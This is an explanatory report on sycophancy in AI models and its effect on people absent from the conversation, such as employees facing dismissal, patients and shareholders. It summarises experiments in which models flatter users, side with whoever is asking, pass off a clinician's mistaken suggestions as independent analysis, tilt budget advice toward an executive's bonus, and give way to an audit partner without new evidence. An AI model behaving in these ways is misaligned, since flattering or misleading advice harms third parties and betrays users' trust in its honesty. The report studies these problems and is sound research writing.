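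Competition doesn't solve this problem, because the company flatters to look reliable to customers who could go elsewhere. Removing rewards for agreement from training would leave that incentive in place, and checking every answer equally would replace flattery with exaggeration. Impressive results in other subjects can make the problem worse, because a failed check damages the AI's reputation more when people expect more of it. The flattery decreases as the AI's reliability on the user's subject approaches the advertised level.

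The paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether companies behave this way. It also assumes that a check reveals the truth, but a manager may never find out whether a dismissal was fair. Still, the pattern of checking is plausible. A manager's most useful check is to ask the employee what happened, and a manager who expected the assistant to endorse dismissal, and then saw it do so, has little reason to ask.

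### When the decision-maker wants cover

The discounting argument assumes that the user wants an accurate answer. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, each user aims only to match her decision to the truth. A manager who has already decided to dismiss someone may instead want an endorsement to show a superior or to ease their own conscience. Such a manager has no reason to discount the flattery, because they wanted it. The employee needs the manager to be accurate but has no influence over how the manager reads the answer.

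Bosses often seem to want agreement from human yes-men to protect their own standing. In Prendergast's theory, a boss who wants honest reports should hide their opinion. But Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* points out that real bosses usually make their opinions clear. One explanation it offers is that a boss's superiors judge the boss partly by whether subordinates agree.

The experiment by Leib and colleagues suggests that advice can protect people from punishment. Participants could give up some of their own money to punish real people who had behaved selfishly. They punished people less if they had been advised to be selfish than if they had received no advice, and more if they had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no difference to the punishment, although participants held people more responsible for following an AI. A manager who cares about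 blame therefore has reason to seek an agreeable assistant and avoid a candid one, whose objections could later count against the manager.

Sceptics can reply that judges don't have to be as lenient as the participants were. A British tribunal can disregard the assistant's approval. Managers may also find AI less useful than a colleague for deflecting blame. Leib and colleagues cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to algorithms.

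Developers can also achieve less when a manager only wants support for a decision already made. Such a manager could reword the question until the assistant agreed, or ask a loyal deputy. A candid assistant would help an employee more if the manager was still undecided.

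## Do models side with whoever is asking?

If an assistant would give a manager and an employee the same assessment of their dispute, its flattery does the employee little harm, and the sceptics are right that no special rule is needed. Researchers can check this with a paired test, which gives a model the same facts twice and changes only who is asking or what that person seems to want. If the answers consistently differ, the facts can't be the reason. Keeping the facts identical is hard, because retelling a dispute from the other side usually changes some details.

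### Conflicts told from both sides

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this kind, built from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and other users vote on whether they behaved badly. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not to be in the wrong, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as if the other party had written it. Each model was then given the two versions separately and could answer only that the writer was or wasn't in the wrong. A model with a consistent view of the conflict would clear one party and blame the other, so the researchers counted how often each model cleared both.

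On average, the 11 models tested between March and September 2025 cleared both parties in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-4o. For the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, it ranged from 49% to 68%. A model that clears both sides would reassure the employee as readily as the manager, but the employee doesn't get to ask it before the dismissal.

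A model that tends not to condemn anyone would also clear both parties, even if it didn't side with users. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of the conflicts, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 68%, one percentage point more than with the original posts. These models seem to have responded much more to how the story was told than to whether the user was a party to it. The distinction makes little difference to an employee whose manager both tells the story and asks the question.

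The conflicts are also personal quarrels in English, and the opinion of Reddit users determines which answer counts as right. ELEPHANT's other scores rate single replies, and *FIGS* (2026) criticises them for counting warmth as sycophancy. But it notes that the two-sided test targets the problem more directly.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test on 1,000 of the conflicts with four more recent models. They tested each model through its public website and through its API, the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but in only 43% on the website. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on the website than through the API. The study can't show which feature of the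 websites made the difference. Managers usually use the website, so a reassuring result from an API test may not apply to the assistant they see.

Instructions also change the result. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant cleared both sides in 24.6% of the 1,591 conflicts by default and in 62.7% when its instructions made it strongly sycophantic. Instructions to be objective lowered the rate only to 19.4%.

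Real conversations seem to contain less flattery than these tests produce. In a 2026 Anthropic study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, an automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. The classifier looked for signs such as undeserved praise and unwillingness to push back. It didn't have the other party's account, so it could easily miss a measured reply in which Claude accepted a one-sided story.

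### Judging a user and judging a stranger

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 posts about personal conflicts, changing only whose story each post appeared to be. They first asked each model to comment on the narrator's actions as if the narrator were a third party, using five wordings of the request and taking the majority verdict. Then they sent the same post as the user's own message.

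In the second stage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of the criticisms it had made of a stranger, GPT-5 40.6% and Llama 3.3 70B 46.3%, with the other models in between. Shifts toward harsher judgements were rare. These rates rest on small numbers because the models had cleared few narrators to begin with (Llama's 4.0% is one post out of 25), but the imbalance was statistically significant for all seven models.

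The prompts in the two stages also differed. The first asked for an evaluation, while the second contained only the post. This could explain some of the missing criticism, because the models may not have treated the post as a request for a verdict. A manager who asks whether dismissal would be reasonable is clearly requesting one.

Information about the user's mood made most of the models more sycophantic. Gemini 2.5 Flash's sycophancy rose by 17 to 25 percentage points. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects. The models often avoided taking a position rather than openly agreeing.

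Small changes of wording can change a model's answer even when the question has a correct one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions with a user's wrong answer. The models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, and more often when the prompt said "I believe" than when it said "They believe". Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor made almost no difference. All seven models were small and are now old, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

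### Legal consultations

A client's first meeting with a lawyer resembles the manager's chat, because only one side is there to tell its story. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as lawyers in such meetings. Legal experts took 461 court cases, 264 under Chinese law and 197 under US law, and separated what the client believed from what the court found. Each model could question a simulated client for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo. The simulated client's answers drew only on what the client believed, but other models graded the memo against both the client's beliefs and the court's findings.

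The best model, GPT-5.5, collected 83.7% of the relevant facts but handled only 58.3% of them correctly in light of the court's findings. It met 57.6% of the experts' criteria for the questions a lawyer should ask. Zhang and colleagues treat a wide gap between the facts a model collects and the facts it handles correctly as a sign that the model has adopted the client's account.

In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but it handled only 10% of the facts correctly and resolved none of the legal issues. It accepted the client's theory that wages were underpaid without first establishing whether a contract or company policy promised the bonus. The absent party this time was the employer, which suggests that the problem isn't a general preference for management.

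*DLawBench* gives no overall rate of sycophancy and never makes the opposing party the client. Some errors may reflect weak legal reasoning. The models also did worse with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk than with clients who challenged them, so missing information seems to have caused more trouble than pressure to agree. The manager's account in the dismissal example is also incomplete.

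None of these tests compares a model's answers to a manager and an employee, a landlord and a tenant, or a teacher and a student when each gives their side of the same story. For those groups, the claim that models favour the user rests on an analogy with personal quarrels and legal interviews.

### Doctors and their first guesses

The evidence is much better in medicine, where researchers can use old cases with a known diagnosis. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models ran in 21 configurations, which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering.

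Each model first read only the case and listed possible diagnoses and next steps. It then read the same case with a clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis. In one version, the notes came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis. In another, they imitated an inexperienced clinician who had missed the diagnosis and suggested steps that could harm the patient. The researchers ran each case 20 times in each condition.

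The researchers were looking for what they call content steering, in which a model absorbs the user's suggestions into its answer and presents the result as its own analysis. A doctor may find this harder to notice than a compliment because it looks like an independent second opinion. Doctors and models often reach the same conclusion separately, so the researchers counted only the increase in overlap after the model had seen the notes.

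The models' lists shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's in 65.8% of runs before the models saw the expert's notes, and in 93.5% afterwards. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. When GPT-4o was tested on a separate set of real exchanges between clinicians and AI, the share with at least three diagnoses in common rose even more, from 8.3% to 79.4%.

The expert's notes raised the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis in every configuration, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this gain is copying, because the notes contained the answer. Misleading notes lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and the loss was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. The averages don't show that good advice is more influential than bad advice, since the expert's notes supplied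 the right diagnosis and the misleading notes left it out.

Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, found larger drops in accuracy when the prompt named a specific wrong diagnosis. In spring 2026 they gave five chatbots 200 dental radiology cases in Turkish. Accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 65.0% with a neutral prompt, but from 28.5% to 44.0% when the prompt added that a specialist favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell less when the prompt made the same suggestion without attributing it to a specialist.

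This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that expertise hardly matters, but their users claimed to be experts themselves, while Geduk's prompts cited someone else. Some apparent flattery of the user may therefore be deference to an authority the user mentions, though a patient suffers either way if that authority is wrong.

### How often models repeated harmful suggestions

Clinicians graded the harmful steps in the misleading notes by how badly they could hurt a patient. Lopez and colleagues measured how many of these steps the models repeated and tested whether a filter would help. The filter runs the same case 20 times and keeps only the suggestions that appear in more than half of the answers.

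| Potential harm | Suggestions repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Suggestions left after the filter | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% | 57.9% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% | 76.3% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% | 83.5% |

The figures before filtering overstate the risk in a single conversation, since a suggestion counts even if it appeared in only one of 20 runs. They also include harmful steps that a model would have proposed without the notes. With high reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39.0% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, yet the notes barely increased its overall overlap with the harmful suggestions. The notes increased GPT-4o's overlap by 34.2 percentage points.

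The filter also discarded 20.5% of the helpful steps in the expert's notes and kept 73.1%. Even with the filter, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still repeated about three in ten or more of the potentially fatal suggestions.

A simpler remedy was to tell the model that the clinician might be wrong. The researchers tried this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by describing the user as inexperienced, adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the notes, or both. With these prompts, the models recovered the correct diagnoses they had lost because of misleading notes, and they still benefited from the expert's notes.

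The prompts also reduced the harmful steps that the models repeated in more than half of the runs. These fell from 23.2% to 2.8% for mild harm, from 24.2% to 1.2% for moderate harm and from 7.7% to 0.5% for severe harm, but only from 3.7% to 2.9% for potentially fatal harm. One of the prompts made GPT-5 more likely to repeat a potentially fatal step at least once.

A doctor who is wrong but confident has no reason to express doubt. A hospital could add a statement of doubt automatically, as the researchers did, but it would then also tell the model that the hospital's best doctors are unsure of themselves.

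### Why useful and harmful deference are hard to separate

A model that never changed its diagnosis would be no use to a doctor who had noticed something it missed. Lopez and colleagues therefore had a simulated clinician challenge each model after it chose a diagnosis. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right.

| Model | Accepts the right diagnosis after getting it wrong | Gives up the right diagnosis for a wrong one |
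|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 80B without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

An ideal model would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Most models that were easy to correct were also easy to mislead. Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead, but it also made the model ignore most valid corrections.

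A rough calculation shows why a developer can't simply choose the more stubborn version. Suppose a doctor and GPT-5 disagree, one of them is right, and the doctor is right in a share q of such disagreements. After the argument, GPT-5 without reasoning ends up with the right diagnosis in this share of cases:

0.864q + 0.543(1 − q)

At the most resistant end of its reasoning settings, the share is about

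0.263q + 0.938(1 − q)

The two versions produce equally good diagnoses when the doctor is right in about 40% of disagreements (q ≈ 0.4), and the more deferential version does better when q is higher. The right amount of deference therefore depends on how reliable the user is, which the model usually doesn't know.

The effect of the clinician's wording also differs by model. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one, but in only 16.5% when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, giving up the correct diagnosis in 42.9% of cases with reasons and 73.9% without. Advice on how to phrase a question that helps with one model may therefore make errors more likely with another.

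Managers also have information that an assistant lacks, so it is often reasonable for the assistant to accept what they say. The models in these experiments could check the clinician's opinion against a full case record, but the assistant in the dismissal example has only the manager's account.

### Advising an executive with a bonus at stake

A user's interests can affect a model's advice even when the user hasn't expressed an opinion. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested this in April 2026 with eight models, most of them already dated, in 5,757 trials. The models advised a fictional company on whether to cut a research programme or a marketing campaign. Either cut would raise the current year's income at the expense of later years.

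A second document showed that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the trials, the company was on course to beat the target by $40,000. In the other half, it was $30,000 short, so a cut could secure the bonus. The researchers also varied whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. In every case, they told it to be objective.

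When the bonus was at stake, models recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget if they reported to the chief executive, 4.3% if they reported to the auditor, and 3.5% if they reported to the board. The bonus had no detectable effect on an equipment purchase that would leave operating income unchanged.

The evidence that the reporting line itself matters is weaker than it looks from the headline figure. The 3.8-point difference between the chief executive and the auditor narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (one-sided p = 0.065), although the difference between the chief executive and the board and auditor combined was significant (p = 0.027). Three of the eight models showed no significant effect even when they reported to the chief executive. The results also can't show how common the problem is, because So and Imas picked the models partly for how they expected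 them to respond.

A follow-up with four models gives clearer evidence of loyalty. The increase was 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's own supervisor and 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive.

Here the shareholders stood to lose, and they took no part in the conversation. A general instruction to consider all stakeholders reduced the effect by only about 3% in the three models that had originally shown it. A specific instruction that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation reduced it by 81% across four models, from 9.7 points to 1.9.

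### When models resist

The most encouraging results come from auditing. In November 2026, *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested nine current models, including three versions each of GPT-6 and Claude, in 6,480 trials. Each model worked for an auditor and estimated what a fictional manufacturer should record in its accounts.

In one case the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. The company explained the gap with two payment plans worth $550,000 each but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported an estimate of $1.4 million. After the model answered, the client's chief financial officer, the partner in charge of the audit or a colleague of the auditor disputed the answer without offering new evidence.

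No model yielded significantly when the chief financial officer asked for a lower estimate. The models gave way in only 2 of the 371 starting trials where they had first reached the supported figure. When the officer also hinted at a job for the auditor, the models referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 when the officer added an irrelevant remark instead.

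The models were less consistent with people inside the audit firm. The GPT-6 and Claude models almost never lowered an estimate for the partner or the colleague, but they raised it in 25% of trials when the partner asked for a higher one and in 19% when the colleague did. They raised it in only 4% of trials when asked just to confirm it. Two open-weight models lowered their estimates for the partner far more often, Gemma 4 31B in all 38 trials and Qwen3.8 27B in 43 of 48.

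When the partner hinted at a promotion for the auditor, the GPT-6 models referred the matter upward in 72% of trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

Wang suggests that models behave alike where professional norms are explicit and differ where the norms leave room for judgement. Under auditing standards, a client's unsupported opinion isn't evidence, and under the profession's ethics code, a job offer from a client is a threat to independence. But the standards allow a partner's review to influence the work, and the code largely lets accountants decide how to respond to a hint of promotion.

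This explanation fits the bonus study, where a specific rule worked but a general reminder didn't. It also fits the medical results, since a doctor can legitimately consider a colleague's diagnosis. But Wang didn't test the models with and without the norms, so other explanations remain possible. The models were newer than those in most of the other studies, they had documents to rely on, and the people who challenged them gave no reasons.

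The chief financial officer was also not the model's user. The models were protecting the auditor they worked for from an outsider, whereas the manager in the dismissal example is the person the assistant works for. The partner is a closer match to that manager because the partner has authority over the auditor's work. Two of the nine models did almost everything the partner asked.

If explicit norms do help, employees in Britain have an advantage, because an assistant that applied the tribunals' requirement of a reasonable investigation would ask the manager what the employee had said. An assistant has no such rule to apply to American at-will employment, or to a landlord's decision not to renew a lease where the law requires no reason. The people with the least legal protection may then also get the least protection from the model, though none of these experiments tested that.

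## Does flattery change decisions about other people?

A flattering assistant harms an employee only if it changes what the manager does. The tests in the previous section recorded what models wrote. A manager may ignore an endorsement, or might have dismissed the employee without it.

Two large experiments from 2026 looked at people's intentions and choices after they had talked to a flattering assistant. In one, flattery made people less willing to make amends after a quarrel. In the other, a measurably sycophantic chatbot moved people away from what they had been inclined to do. These findings seem contradictory mostly because the two studies compared flattery with different things.

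### Quarrels and apologies

Myra Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). In two of their three experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or disapproved of it, and then wrote a message to the other party.

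In the remaining experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to disapprove of the participant's actions or to endorse them about as often as leading commercial models do. Participants then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

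| Experiment | Participants | Rise in feeling right after flattery (scale of 1 to 7) | Fall in willingness to make amends (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 points (62%) | 1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | 1.53 points (43%) | 1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 1.04 points (25%) | 0.49 points (10%) |

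The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, but they were statistically significant in all three. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other party, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice.

The other party to the quarrel is in the same position as the employee in the dismissal example. The flattering replies were less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. This may be how flattery reduces the willingness to make amends, although the researchers didn't test this directly. A manager whose assistant never mentions the employee's side has less reason to ask about it.

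Neither the tone of a reply nor its label affected people's judgements. People trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger among participants who saw the adviser as objective, and many described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". A manager who consults an assistant for an impartial second opinion may therefore be especially easy to influence.

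Everyone in the study received advice, so the results can't show whether flattery made people more stubborn or criticism made them more apologetic. Cheng's team considered a neutral reply, but found that people often read neutrality as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the wrong. The researchers had asked for ambiguous and fairly low-stakes conflicts, according to an earlier version of the paper, so some of the people who declined to apologise may not have been at fault.

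### Thirty economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that received no advice. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 Americans, each of whom made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. The set included investing money, estimating taxes, forecasting a company's earnings and sharing money with a stranger. The researchers took almost the whole set from an earlier study, so they couldn't pick tasks to suit a conclusion.

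For each decision, participants read the rules and indicated which way they were leaning. They then did one of three things before making their final choice:

- decided without a chatbot;
- talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot, which the researchers had designed to resemble ChatGPT;
- talked for about three minutes to the same chatbot with an extra instruction to help users feel confident in their leaning.

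The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning, and in all 30 tasks it agreed with users more than it disagreed. If users had accepted these points uncritically, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

Without a chatbot, the two sides' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. A standard deviation measures how widely choices typically spread around their average. The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more flattering version raised the share of supportive points to 77%, but its effect on the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

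Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82.3% expected the opposite, that advice from a sycophantic chatbot would push people apart. The survey may have encouraged this answer because its questions about sycophancy came first. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared the forecasts with a more cautious estimate, which for three yes-or-no tasks used people's certainty instead of their choices. By that measure, the gap between people still shrank by 0.13 standard deviations, contrary to most forecasts.

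The most likely explanation is that the chatbot gave people useful information along with the flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to it. The gap also narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or raised more opposing points, but not in longer ones, so extra time to think probably wasn't the cause. In the discounting model described earlier, users also correct for the flattery they expect. Consistent with this, the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly.

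A narrower gap is not necessarily good for the people affected by a decision. If the same thing happened with dismissals, managers inclined to dismiss someone would become a little more lenient, and managers inclined to keep someone would become a little harsher. The two shifts in the experiment were almost equal, at 0.11 and 0.10 standard deviations, so some employees would gain, others would lose, and the total number of dismissals might not change. Employees need the right people to keep their jobs, and the improvement on tasks with a correct answer is only indirect evidence that this would happen more often.

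### The tasks that affected other people

Eight of the 30 tasks involved moral or social concerns. In the dictator game, participants had $3 and could send any of it to a stranger. The researchers doubled whatever they sent, but there was a 10% chance that it was lost. In the public goods game, three strangers each decided how much to pay into a shared fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.2 and divided equally. Each dollar paid in therefore returned 40 cents to the person who gave it and 40 cents to each of the other two.

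The task closest to a manager's decision was about fairness. Two strangers had competed at transcribing letters, and the winner had received $3. Participants knew there was a 75% chance that performance had decided the contest and a 25% chance that a coin flip had. They could transfer up to half of the $3 to the loser, and gained nothing either way. The researchers carried out some participants' decisions with real money.

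In two conversations about the public goods game, both users leaned toward contributing little. The ordinary chatbot worked out one user's private cost, pointed out that the group would gain, and suggested a moderate contribution. That user contributed $1.61. The more flattering chatbot told the other user that trusting their instincts would help them feel secure, and that user contributed nothing. The users were different people, and the researchers picked the conversations as examples, so the conversations don't prove that the chatbot caused the difference.

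The evidence that advice brings people together is weaker for the eight tasks than for the other 22. On the more cautious measure, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations in the eight tasks, compared with 0.16 in the others. The 0.07 was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the two groups of tasks. Experts had forecast that the gap would widen by 0.13 in the eight tasks, and the result is precise enough to cast doubt on that forecast. Only one of the 30 tasks, about the price of coffee, showed even marginally significant signs of pushing people apart.

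The direction people moved in is more revealing than the gap. In at least five of the eight tasks, the option the researchers coded as "up" was the kinder one, such as sending a substantial amount, cooperating with a partner or telling a customer the truth about an investment. The table shows how far each group moved compared with people without a chatbot.

| Initial leaning in the eight moral tasks | Ordinary chatbot | More flattering chatbot |
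|---|---|---|
| "Up" (usually the kinder option) | +0.03 | +0.14 |
| "Down" (usually the less kind option) | +0.10 | +0.06 |

Of these four changes, only the 0.14 was clearly significant. Stronger flattery seems to have made people who leaned toward kindness kinder, but there is no sign that it made the others more selfish. This is only suggestive, because an upward change didn't mean the same thing in every task. In the carbon-offset task, for instance, it meant valuing the offset less. But the result counts against the idea that flattery always harms third parties. If a manager is inclined to give an employee another chance, a flattering assistant may encourage that too.

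Unlike a dismissal, these games had stakes of only a few dollars and involved anonymous people. The chatbot also usually received a fair summary of each problem, because 86% of participants sent the researchers' default opening message unchanged. The manager in the dismissal example gave a one-sided summary.

### Why the two studies don't contradict each other

Cheng's team compared an AI that endorses the user with one that disapproves, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main result compares a moderately flattering AI with no AI. A flattering assistant can be worse than a candid adviser but still better than no assistant if it also provides enough information.

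The comparison between Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots is the closest match to the *Science* study, and the two studies agree there. The more flattering chatbot left people's choices about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, it also made people more certain that their initial leaning had been right, as flattery did in the quarrels.

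| Comparison | Effect on people's decisions or intentions | Effect on certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing AI against disapproving AI (Cheng's team) | Less willing to make amends | More convinced of being right |
| Ordinary chatbot against no chatbot (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Opposing choices 0.22 closer | No clear change in certainty about the initial leaning |
| More flattering chatbot against no chatbot (Conlon and Schwardmann) | No significant change | More certain of the initial leaning |

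The right comparison for the dismissal example depends on the question. A hospital or employer deciding whether to allow assistants should compare them with no assistant, or with whatever advice people would otherwise get. A court or regulator deciding whether a developer should have built a less flattering model should compare the model with a more candid one. Liability for a defective design depends on the second comparison, so Conlon and Schwardmann's main result doesn't excuse developers. Their experiment also suggests that a more flattering design produces worse advice.

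The experiment also gives a rough idea of when flattery would outweigh the information. As the share of supportive points rose from 62% to 77%, the amount by which advice narrowed the gap fell from 0.22 standard deviations to almost nothing. If the trend continued, advice would start to push people apart once about 80% of its points supported the user. This is an extrapolation from two averages, and the threshold surely varies by subject. But the assistant in the dismissal example raised no opposing points, so it was well beyond the range in which the experiment found a benefit.

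### Do users want to be flattered?

The studies' findings about what users like also seem to conflict. In the *Science* experiments, participants rated flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. Participants in the live chats were 13% more willing to return to the flattering chatbot for similar questions. Cheng's team concluded that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

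Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the less flattering of the two chatbots. On five-point scales, they rated the more flattering one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference was marginally significant. Their choice had a small chance of determining which chatbot they would get later, so they had some reason to answer honestly.

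People preferred some flattery to outright disapproval, but they didn't prefer a lot of flattery to a moderate amount. The subject probably matters too, since someone describing a quarrel may want comfort, while someone who can win $3 for a correct answer wants information. Participants were less interested in talking to an AI about the moral tasks than about the others, and more interested when a task had a correct answer.

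Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much flattery as users like. All 102 other models they tested gave more supporting points than opposing ones, and about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. If they are right, competition won't make assistants much more flattering, but it won't remove the flattery either. The amount a manager likes may still be too much for the employee, who has no say in which assistant the manager uses.

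### Doctors who tell the AI their diagnosis first

Among this report's examples, doctors are the only people whose decisions with AI assistants have been tested in any detail. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports on 70 US doctors who worked through written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The others first answered using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then gave their answers to the AI and could revise them after reading its analysis.

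Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after reading the AI's analysis. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points, so it could easily have missed a real difference of three points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

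The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. To check, they took 29 cases from each group and counted how often the AI's list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses. This happened in 3% of cases when the AI had not seen the doctor's answer and 48% when it had. For recommended next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%.

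Lopez and colleagues later measured this kind of content steering on a larger scale, but here it occurred while doctors were using the system to make decisions. The system also summarized where the doctor and the AI agreed. If the AI had copied the doctor's list, some of that agreement was meaningless, and the doctor couldn't tell from the summary which part. Nearly all participants (96 to 97%) said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

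The copying did not cancel out the AI's benefit. Among doctors who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues didn't test whether the AI's advice was worse in the cases where it had copied more. The 75% used for the comparison with no AI comes from the first answers of doctors who later revised them, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time.

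Doctors who saw the AI's answer first may have made better final decisions because their own guesses hadn't influenced it, or because they were following a good adviser (the AI scored 87% on its own). Either way, patients seem to lose nothing if the doctor doesn't share a first guess until the AI has answered. The trial used written cases based on real ones, rather than actual patients.

### When doctors trust a wrong answer

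Flattery in medicine can do harm only if doctors let an AI influence them, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing those of an AI system that cited medical sources. They also judged whether the sources supported the AI's answers.

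The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, they changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Citations made them more likely to accept both good and bad advice. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors abandoned the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI's answer, and in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support.

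The citations may not have caused all of this difference. The doctors rated the sources themselves, and a doctor the AI had already persuaded may have been more inclined to see support in them. The result still raises a worry about flattery, because an assistant that lacks evidence can usually find a source that appears to support a doctor's first guess.

The AI system in this study didn't see the doctor's answer, so it couldn't flatter anyone. But the figures give an idea of how much harm flattery could do. If the system had repeated each doctor's first answer, and no doctor had then changed it, the 23 harmful changes would not have happened, but neither would the 110 corrections, and 87 more answers would have been wrong. Real assistants copy only part of what doctors tell them, so the actual harm would be smaller. It would also be hard to notice, because the doctor would never see the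 better answer.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* and the abstract of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describe a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. One group's ChatGPT advice was free of errors, while the other's contained serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of participants consulted it, and those in the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower.

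Researchers have also tried small changes to software that make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several with 199 people. One required users to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, and another made them wait for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but users rated the most effective designs worst. A developer that follows user ratings would tend to remove the designs that work best.

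Such nudges were not designed to counter flattery. Asking doctors to decide first helps if the AI answers without seeing their decision. But if doctors type their decision into the chat, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI can copy it.

### Executives, managers and delegated dishonesty

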